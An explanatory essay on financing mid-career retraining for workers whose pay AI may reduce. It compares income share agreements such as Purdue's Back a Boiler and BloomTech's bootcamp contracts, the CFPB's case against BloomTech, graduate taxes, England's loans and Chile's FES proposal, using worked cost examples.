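About 3,300 students joined before Yale closed the plan in 1978. More than twenty years later, many were still paying, and some threatened to sue. In 1999 Yale paid off part of the debt for those who had not defaulted. Richard Levin, then Yale's president, told the Yale Daily News that the experiment had "good intentions but several design flaws". The main flaw was that the plan had no outside investor to absorb losses. Displaced workers who pooled their debts this way would have the same problem if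 AI cut pay for most of them at the same time.

### Purdue's Back a Boiler

Purdue University in Indiana avoided the shared debt by offering individual contracts. Its "Back a Boiler" program offered them from 2016 to 2022 to students who had used up their cheaper federal loans. Students who signed up in the first two years paid 2.5% to 5.4% of their earnings for each $10,000 received, for about seven to ten years. They could never owe more than two and a half times what they had received. Anyone who was looking for work, or working full-time for less than $20,000 a year, paid nothing, and those months still counted toward the contract's length.

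Students who received larger sums gave up a large share of their pay. One student told Alabama Public Radio (2019) about a contract for $50,000 in return for roughly 15% of income over eight years. On a $60,000 salary, the payments would total about $72,000.

Purdue set the share of income a student owed according to major and year. Pollack (2025), in *Promising New Insights From Purdue University's ISA Program*, reports that chemical engineering students paid at most 3.93% per $10,000 of funding, while sociology students paid at least 4.52%. Varying the share is a standard defense against adverse selection, because an engineer offered the sociologist's terms would probably refuse them. Graduates in different majors paid similar amounts, since the engineers' higher salaries offset their smaller shares, although critics had worried that students in low-paid fields would pay more for their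 education.

Mumford tested whether students with poor prospects were more likely to sign. In the first two years, students could learn their terms only by applying, so nearly everyone who was seriously interested applied. Purdue approved 860 applications, and students accepted 442 of the offers. Those who accepted had similar test scores to those who refused, and slightly better earlier grades. A survey found no difference in how the two groups felt about risk or debt. In a 2022 version of the study, however, Mumford found that the size of the income share and the students' parents influenced who accepted.

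These results need not contradict Herbst and Hendren, whose theory concerns information hidden from the funder. A funder can see grades and test scores and take them into account when setting the price. Purdue's students also had poor alternatives. Most of those who turned down the ISA used Parent PLUS loans, federal loans to parents that then charged 7.1% interest, so even students with good prospects had some reason to choose the ISA.

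Students with ISAs started work on $3,000 to $5,000 a year less than similar students without them. Mumford regards this as moral hazard, in which a graduate who owes a percentage of income might, for example, take a more enjoyable job at lower pay. Herbst and Hendren suggest it may be adverse selection, if students who already planned on lower-paid work were more likely to sign. Mumford's data cannot fully separate the two. The funder loses money in either case. With a 5% income share, a $5,000 pay gap reduces payments by $250 a year, or $2,000 over eight years, on contracts that averaged about $13,000.

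The program also appeared to help. Participants were 3 percentage points more likely to graduate, and the difference was nearly 17 points for Hispanic students.

Whether students got a good deal depends on how long one follows them. Mumford projected early on that more than 90% of applicants would pay less in total with a Parent PLUS loan. Yet by 2024, according to Pollack, 58% to 74% of participants had paid less than they would have on such a loan. Both could be right, because ISA payments rise with pay and many contracts still had years to run. Pollack works for Jobs for the Future, a nonprofit that supports ISAs, but expects the share who pay less with an ISA to fall.

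Purdue stopped offering new contracts in 2022 when Vemo, the company that managed the payments, left the market, so the closure does not show that adverse selection made the program fail. The program may have been too small to attract another company, with not much more than $14 million in contracts by one university count.

### Coding bootcamps and the fall in hiring

ISAs for adult training grew mainly out of coding bootcamps, short courses that prepare people for software jobs. BloomTech, which opened in 2017 as Lambda School, taught web development, data science and backend engineering in six to nine months. Students could pay the $20,000 tuition with an ISA. If they found a related job paying more than $50,000, they owed 17% of their income, according to *CFPB Fines Vocational School for Deceiving Students, Hiding Finance Charges* (2024).

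The threshold protected graduates who did not find software work, but it created a steep jump in payments. A programmer whose salary rose from $50,000 to $50,001 went from owing nothing to owing about $8,500 a year. This gave graduates a stronger reason to stay below the threshold than Australian student borrowers had in 2005, although few people can choose their salary so precisely.

It also left the funder badly exposed to a fall in hiring. A graduate who found a qualifying job at $60,000 and paid for two years would pay $20,400, just enough to cover the tuition. The average payment across all students would depend on how many found such a job.

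| Students who find a qualifying job | Average collected per student |
|---|---|
| 86% | $17,500 |
| 50% | $10,200 |
| 30% | $6,100 |

In its case against BloomTech, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) found in April 2024 that the school had advertised job placement rates as high as 86%, when its internal figures were closer to 50% and sometimes as low as 30%. AI need not have caused this gap, but it could produce the same losses by reducing junior hiring.

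Most of the loss would come at once because the students had trained for similar jobs. A funder with contracts in nursing, trucking and programming could cover a bad year for programmers with payments from the other two fields, but a bootcamp that teaches only software could not. Even graduates who found work would pay nothing if competition pushed junior salaries below $50,000.

Employers in occupations exposed to AI have so far mainly cut back on hiring young people. Many bootcamp students are older, but they also apply for junior jobs.

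### Whether the funder has reason to teach lasting skills

Supporters of ISAs hope they will improve courses as well as insure students. Edelman (2022), in *Back a Boiler*, argues from experience at the Purdue Research Foundation that sharing the risk aligns a funder's interests with a student's. A college that is paid from its graduates' earnings, instead of collecting tuition in advance, receives less if they can't find work. It therefore has a reason to drop outdated courses and help graduates find jobs, and it may notice a fall in demand for a skill long before a student could.

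The length of the contract determines how far ahead the school looks. Suppose it can teach either a fashionable skill that pays $70,000 a year for two years and $45,000 a year for the next six, or a more durable one that pays $60,000 a year throughout. Over eight years, the worker would earn $410,000 with the fashionable skill and $480,000 with the durable one.

| Contract | School collects for the fashionable skill | School collects for the durable skill |
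|---|---|---|
| 17% for two years | $23,800 | $20,400 |
| 5% for eight years | $20,500 | $24,000 |

A school with the two-year contract earns more by teaching the skill that soon loses its value. The eight-year contract removes that incentive, but the school waits much longer for its money and may need to borrow in the meantime.

Schools can avoid the wait by selling the contracts to investors, as BloomTech did with many of its own, but this largely removes their incentive to teach well. If a school spends $10,000 on teaching a student and sells the contract for $14,000 at enrollment, it makes $4,000 even if the student never finds a job. Investors could pay less for contracts from weak schools, but they would need honest placement figures to identify them. A rule that schools must keep half of every contract would leave them with a substantial loss when their graduates don't find work.

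Purdue's program had a milder version of the same weakness. Inside INdiana Business' *Millions Raised For 'Back a Boiler'* reports that the research foundation raised $10.2 million for the program and that its second fund had 11 investors. The fund paid students' tuition to the university at the start of the semester. If graduates earned little, the fund's investors lost money rather than the departments that had taught them.

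Even a school that keeps its contracts has a reason to prefer applicants who would have done well anyway, since it may improve its results by selecting them instead of teaching better. Older workers are at a particular disadvantage because they have fewer working years left. A 60-year-old who earns $60,000 and retires at 65 would pay only $15,000 under the 5% contract, compared with $24,000 from a younger worker. The school would have to charge the older worker 8% to collect the same amount.

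### Funds that do not need a profit

Outcome-based funds are meant to keep the insurance without relying on private profit. A charity or government pays for the training, and graduates who find good jobs repay the fund so that it can train more people. The fund can accept some adverse selection because its backers are willing to lose part of their money, which in effect provides the subsidy that Herbst and Hendren recommend.

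If the fund aimed only to recover its money, it could charge just under 4% of earnings, instead of 5%, over eight years for the $20,000 course. It could also hold back part of the training provider's fee until the student had been in work for a year, so that the provider would still have a financial stake in the result even though the fund owned the contract.

The fund would still shrink if AI devalued the skill. If every graduate ended up in a $40,000 job, each would repay about $12,600, and the repayments from 100 students would train only 63 more. Donors would have to add money just as demand for retraining rose. A donor-supported fund could suit a trial with a few hundred workers, but only a government could cover losses of that size for hundreds of thousands.

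### Whether the law treats an ISA as a loan

Purdue's Back a Boiler – ISA Fund's *Participation Disclosure* (2019) told students in capital letters that the contract was not a loan or credit. The CFPB disagreed with similar statements by BloomTech, finding that the school's ISAs were loans with an average finance charge of around $4,000 and that BloomTech had wrongly marketed them as risk-free.

The order banned BloomTech from consumer lending and its chief executive, Austen Allred, from student lending for ten years. They had to pay more than $164,000 in penalties, stop collecting from graduates without a qualifying job, and let students withdraw without penalty. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB takes action against BloomTech Inc. for ISAs that violate TILA* (2024) notes that the CFPB also cited the Holder Rule, perhaps for the first time. This rule lets people whose credit contracts change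 hands raise the same complaints against the new owner as against the original seller, which gives investors a reason to check whether a school is telling students the truth.

Treating ISAs as loans brings them under the Truth in Lending Act, which requires lenders to disclose the cost of credit. This is hard to do when the cost depends on future pay. The 5% contract amounts to about 15% interest a year for a worker who earns $90,000 and 4% for one who earns $60,000, while a worker who earns $40,000 pays back less than the price of the course. A single rate would mislead most students, so a table of payments at several salaries would be more useful.

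McElroy and Sherman (2024), in *CFPB's Expanding Scope Evident In Coding Bootcamp Fine*, count this order as at least the CFPB's third action on ISAs, and it appears to be the latest as of December 2026. Such an order binds only the companies and people it names, so another provider could still argue that a contract with no balance is not a loan, though at considerable legal risk.

Recent limits on federal loans for graduate students might have given ISAs a new opening, because students must now find more money elsewhere. Yale, which tried income-based payments half a century ago, responded with a new program of ordinary loans, according to InvestmentNews' *Yale, Penn prepare student-loan options as Trump caps grad debt* (2025).

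## Graduate taxes as a way to pay for retraining

A graduate tax takes a share of people's earnings, like an income share agreement (ISA), but by law instead of by contract. Everyone who accepts state-funded training owes the tax for a fixed number of years.

Suppose the state pays for the 45-year-old's $20,000 course and charges the worker 2% of all earnings for the next 20 years. The worker would pay a total of $36,000 on a salary of $90,000, $24,000 on $60,000 and $16,000 on $40,000. These totals are the same as under the ISA, which took 5% for eight years, because both charges come to 40% of one year's pay.

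But the state waits much longer for its money. If the three salaries are equally likely, the state earns about 2.4% a year above inflation, compared with 5.6% for the ISA's funder. Few private investors would accept 2.4%, but it is slightly more than the 2% the government paid to borrow in the earlier loan example.

### Who can still avoid the tax

Because a graduate tax is compulsory, it solves the problem that undermines income-share agreements (ISAs). A worker who is sure of earning $90,000 can refuse to sign an ISA, but cannot refuse the tax after taking state-funded training. That worker pays $16,000 more than the course cost, which helps cover the $4,000 that the state loses on the worker earning $40,000.

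People can avoid the tax by paying for their own courses. For someone certain to earn $90,000, the tax costs as much as a loan at 6.4% above inflation, so anyone at that income with savings or a cheaper loan would do better to pay privately. At $60,000 the equivalent rate is only 1.8% above inflation, and most people would still use public money. A government could also tax people who paid privately, but it would be charging them for courses they had already bought.

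The tax also affects who trains, because it falls on the whole salary, not just the raise from training. Suppose a course would raise one worker's pay from $100,000 to $101,500. Over 20 years the worker would gain $30,000, more than the course costs, but would owe $40,600 in tax and so would refuse. Another worker, whose pay would rise from $30,000 to $30,800, would gain $16,000 and owe $12,320. That worker would accept, although the course costs more than it adds to their pay.

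A third way to avoid the tax is to emigrate. A worker who earns $90,000 and moves abroad after five years would have paid $9,000 of the $36,000. A lender can still claim an unpaid balance from someone overseas, but most countries don't tax the wages of people who live and work abroad. The United States is unusual in taxing its citizens wherever they live.

### How the tax changes the reward for work

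A 2% graduate tax takes two cents of every extra dollar a worker earns, at any income, for the full 20 years. The income-contingent loan takes nine cents of each dollar above $35,000, but only until the borrower has repaid it. The table shows what each would take from a worker who earned an extra $1,000 a year for all 20 years.

| Yearly pay | Tax: added rate | Tax: extra paid | Loan: added rate | Loan: extra paid |
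|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 2% for 20 years | $400 | None | $0 |
| $40,000 | 2% for 20 years | $400 | 9% for 20 years | $1,800 |
| $60,000 | 2% for 20 years | $400 | 9% for about 9 years | $0 |
| $90,000 | 2% for 20 years | $400 | 9% for about 4 years | $0 |

The income-contingent loan discourages extra work mainly among people who will never repay it in full, while a graduate tax discourages it at every income. But for the worker earning $40,000, the tax discourages extra work less than the loan does.

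The rate can be as low as 2% because the tax applies from the first dollar of income. With the loan's $35,000 threshold, the state would have to charge about 4.5% to raise the same amount. The worker earning $40,000 would then pay about $4,500 in total instead of $16,000. But the worker earning $90,000 would pay $49,000 for a $20,000 course and have a much stronger reason to avoid public funding.

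### Why Britain chose loans that resemble a tax

Britain has debated graduate taxes for decades without adopting one. In 1997 the Dearing committee, a government-appointed inquiry into higher education, recommended that graduates contribute about a quarter of the average cost of their tuition through income-contingent payments. The Browne Review considered a graduate tax in 2010 and rejected it. It objected that universities would depend on the government for money, with no link between a student's payments and their chosen course. It also objected that the tax would take decades to raise enough, so public spending would have to rise in the meantime.

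The loans that England adopted instead work much like a graduate tax for borrowers who never repay them in full. Suppose the worker earning $60,000 had borrowed $50,000 for fees and living costs, and still repaid $2,250 a year. Without real interest, the debt would last about 22 years. At three percentage points above inflation, the highest rate on England's Plan 2 loans, it would last 37 years. The lender forgives Plan 2 balances after 30 years, so at that rate the worker would pay 9% of income above the threshold for all 30 years, and borrowing $5,000 less would not reduce the payments.

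Postponing forgiveness to 40 years, as England has done for newer loans, gives some borrowers time to repay in full but makes the rest pay for most of their careers. The loan then differs from a graduate tax only in that the highest earners can still clear the debt and stop paying. This protects them from paying many times what their course cost, but limits how much they contribute towards losses on other people's loans.

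### Chile's attempt

Chile came close to adopting a graduate tax under another name. Its students have taken out state-guaranteed loans since 2006, and the arrears rate had reached 67.9% by June 2025 (Arzola, *Análisis del FES*, 2025). In October 2024 President Gabriel Boric's government proposed replacing the loans with a scheme called FES. The finance minister described it as a revolving fund, not a loan (Ministerio de Hacienda, *Ministro Marcel ante proyecto de Fin al CAE*, 2024). Former students would pay a share of their income for two years per semester of funded study, up to 20 years.

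Libertad y Desarrollo's *Cuatro críticas al proyecto que reemplaza al Crédito con Aval del Estado* (2024), a critique from a free-market think tank, gives the original rates. Graduates would pay nothing on roughly the first 500,000 pesos of monthly income, 13% on income from there up to 750,000 pesos, and 15% on anything above that. Nobody would pay more than 7% of their total income, or 8% if they earned over about 3 million pesos a month.

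Under those rules, the 7% limit would have taken effect at about 1 million pesos a month, dropping the charge on each extra peso from 15% to 7%. Middle earners would therefore have had a weaker incentive than high earners to raise their pay. The monthly charge would also have jumped from 210,000 to about 240,000 pesos once pay passed 3 million pesos a month. Similar jumps led Australian borrowers to keep their incomes down.

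Libertad y Desarrollo called the scheme a tax because payments did not depend on the cost of the course. It cites an estimate that 37% of eligible university students would pay more than the state had spent on them, rising to 75% in medicine and civil engineering. In July 2025 the government proposed letting people apply to stop paying once they had completed 90% of their term and paid at least 3.5 times the regulated fee for their course, according to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Ejecutivo ingresa indicaciones a proyecto que crea el nuevo Financiamiento* (2025). This would save someone with a 20-year term at most two years of payments, and Arzola estimates that only 1.6% of people would pay 3.5 times the fee.

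The same amendments let students ask the state to cover only half the regulated fee, in return for paying half the usual contribution later. This made the scheme more flexible, but it also meant that students who expected high pay and whose families had money could halve their tax.

In a scenario that Arzola presented to Chile's Senate, some of the people who would pay most stay out of the scheme. By the tenth year, their absence cuts spending by about 6% but revenue by 22%. Arzola criticized the bill and calculated part of the scenario herself, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Because of this risk, the government limited the scheme to 80,000 new participants a year. The budget director, Martínez (2025), acknowledged in *Nuevo Sistema de Financiamiento para la Educación Superior (FES)* that the results were sensitive to how many people used the scheme.

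Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Un financiamiento justo y sostenible* (2025) reports that the economist Lorraine Dearden, one of the scheme's supporters, told Chilean legislators it would make student finance much fairer and more efficient. She found that payments on the existing loans averaged 14.3% of borrowers' pay, about twice the limit for most people under the new scheme.

Revenue would have arrived slowly. In the official forecast, which Arzola reproduces, the state would have spent about 867 billion pesos in the first year and collected nothing until the third. In the tenth year, contributions would have covered only 63% of that year's spending. Over the decade, the scheme would have paid out about 5.9 trillion pesos (roughly US$6 billion) more than it collected. The government nevertheless expected to save money overall, because it would also end the old loans, abolish tuition scholarships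 and postpone an expansion of free tuition.

An accounting dispute made that gap harder to finance. A government can record a loan it makes as an asset, but Chile's comptroller objected that FES payments could not count as a financial asset, partly because nobody knew how much each person would pay. In December 2025 Martínez said the government was working on changes to make the scheme qualify more clearly as a loan. Any graduate tax faces this problem, because tying payments to income insures students but also makes the state's claim on them hard to value.

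The Chamber of Deputies passed the bill in August 2025, but it had not become law when Boric left office in March 2026. By June, El Dínamo's *¿De qué consenso técnico habla Boric?* (2026) was calling it a failure. Boric blamed the opposition, while the newspaper pointed to objections from the fiscal council, the comptroller and universities. The new president, José Antonio Kast, has toughened collection of the old loans. His education minister is María Paz Arzola, the critic mentioned earlier, whom T13's *Ministra de Educación* (2026) describes as a former researcher at Libertad y Desarrollo. In 2025 she recommended a subsidized income-contingent loan with a known interest rate and a final date for forgiveness.

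Chile had not replaced the old loans by late 2026. Canal 13's *Proyecto “Sueldos Protegidos”* reports that a separate bill, which would stop creditors from seizing borrowers' wages, had gone to a congressional committee.

### Who should pay for mid-career retraining

Chile designed its scheme mainly for young students. Critics complained that it left out older students and adults who work while studying, although people over 30 make up 19% of enrollment (El Mercurio's *Los otros reparos al FES* (2025)). Kast's government has since proposed limiting free university tuition to people under 30, according to Times Higher Education's *Fears of free tuition crackdown as Chile moves to exempt over-30s* (2026).

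A low tax that lasts 20 years works poorly for older workers. A 60-year-old who earns $60,000 and retires at 65 would pay only $6,000 under the 2% tax, less than a third of the cost of the course. Chile's rule, which tied the length of payment to the length of study, would work better for them. After a one-year course, the same worker would pay 7% of earnings for four years, or $16,800 in total, though $4,200 a year would be a heavy burden.

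A government could also spread the cost beyond the people who retrain. If 100,000 American workers took the $20,000 course each year, the annual cost would be $2 billion. After 20 years, a tax limited to those who had retrained would fall on two million people. The table compares that tax with a charge on all workers with degrees, assuming there are 60 million of them, and with a charge on all 170 million workers.

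| Who pays | Average yearly charge | Who insures whom |
|---|---|---|
| People who retrained | $1,000 | Those whose retraining succeeds cover those whose retraining fails |
| All graduates | $33 | Graduates in secure jobs cover people who have to retrain |
| All workers | $12 | Everyone in work covers people who have to retrain |

A tax on people who retrained has the clearest justification, because everyone who pays it received retraining. But it insures them only against earning less than others who retrained, and they still bear the cost of AI's damage as a group.

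A tax on all graduates would also collect money from people whose careers AI has not harmed, and no graduate could avoid it by paying for their own retraining. But many graduates have already paid for their degrees, and a badly paid graduate would have to help fund retraining for an electrician without a degree, who would not pay the tax. Charging all workers would avoid this arbitrary division and barely affect anyone's reward for working. Like wage insurance, it would make cashiers help pay for a designer's new career, but this would be less unfair if the charge were a percentage of pay.

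Under either of the broader taxes, people who retrain would pay almost nothing extra for doing so. They would have little reason to turn down a course that was unlikely to help them, so the government would have to judge courses itself or ration places.

The broader taxes have a large advantage in timing, because the government can collect them from the first year. If only people who retrained paid the tax, at 2% of earnings, revenue would not cover each year's spending until the 17th year. By then the government would have spent $16.8 billion more than it had collected, and it would not recover the money until about the 50th year, even without interest. Income-contingent loans to the same workers would bring in about twice as much in the first year of repayment.

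### If AI lowers earnings across the whole group

Those forecasts assume that retrained workers earn an average of about $63,000. If AI pushed all of them down to $40,000, the 2% tax would raise $1.6 billion a year instead of $2.5 billion once the scheme was fully running. Annual revenue would never reach the $2 billion that the courses cost each year. Raising the rate to 2.5% would close the gap, but it would charge more to people whose pay had just fallen sharply. Members of Yale's pooled-debt plan faced a similar problem when their classmates stopped paying.

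An exempt band makes revenue fall faster than pay. Under Chile's original rates, someone earning 900,000 pesos a month would have paid 55,000. If their pay fell by 20%, to 720,000, their payment would have dropped by almost half, to 28,600. This is good insurance for the worker, but expensive for the state if many people's pay falls at once. The 7% limit would soften the loss, because someone whose pay fell by 20%, from 2 million pesos to 1.6 million, would also pay only 20% less. Total revenue would still fall by more than 20% if everyone's pay fell by 20%.

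Chile's government tested some risks. Martínez reported that if 1% of contributors moved into informal work, revenue would be 1.39% lower in the tenth year. She also called the assumption of 1% annual wage growth conservative. Neither figure shows what would happen if graduate pay fell for a decade. Libertad y Desarrollo had warned that a jobs crisis would leave fewer workers to pay for the same number of students.

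Taxing all graduates gives less protection against AI than their number suggests, because AI may lower pay in many graduate occupations at once. Suppose graduate pay fell by 20% and three million people a year needed the course instead of 100,000. The bill would rise to $60 billion a year, or $1,000 for each graduate, when graduates were earning less. Spreading the bill over all workers would lower it to about $350 each.

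Even a tax on all workers would raise less if AI moved income from wages to the owners of capital. Chile's proposal would have counted dividends and capital gains as income, but this helps only if the people who pay the tax own enough capital to share in AI's gains. A government that expects most of those gains to go to investors would need to tax investors who never retrained, which a graduate tax does not do.
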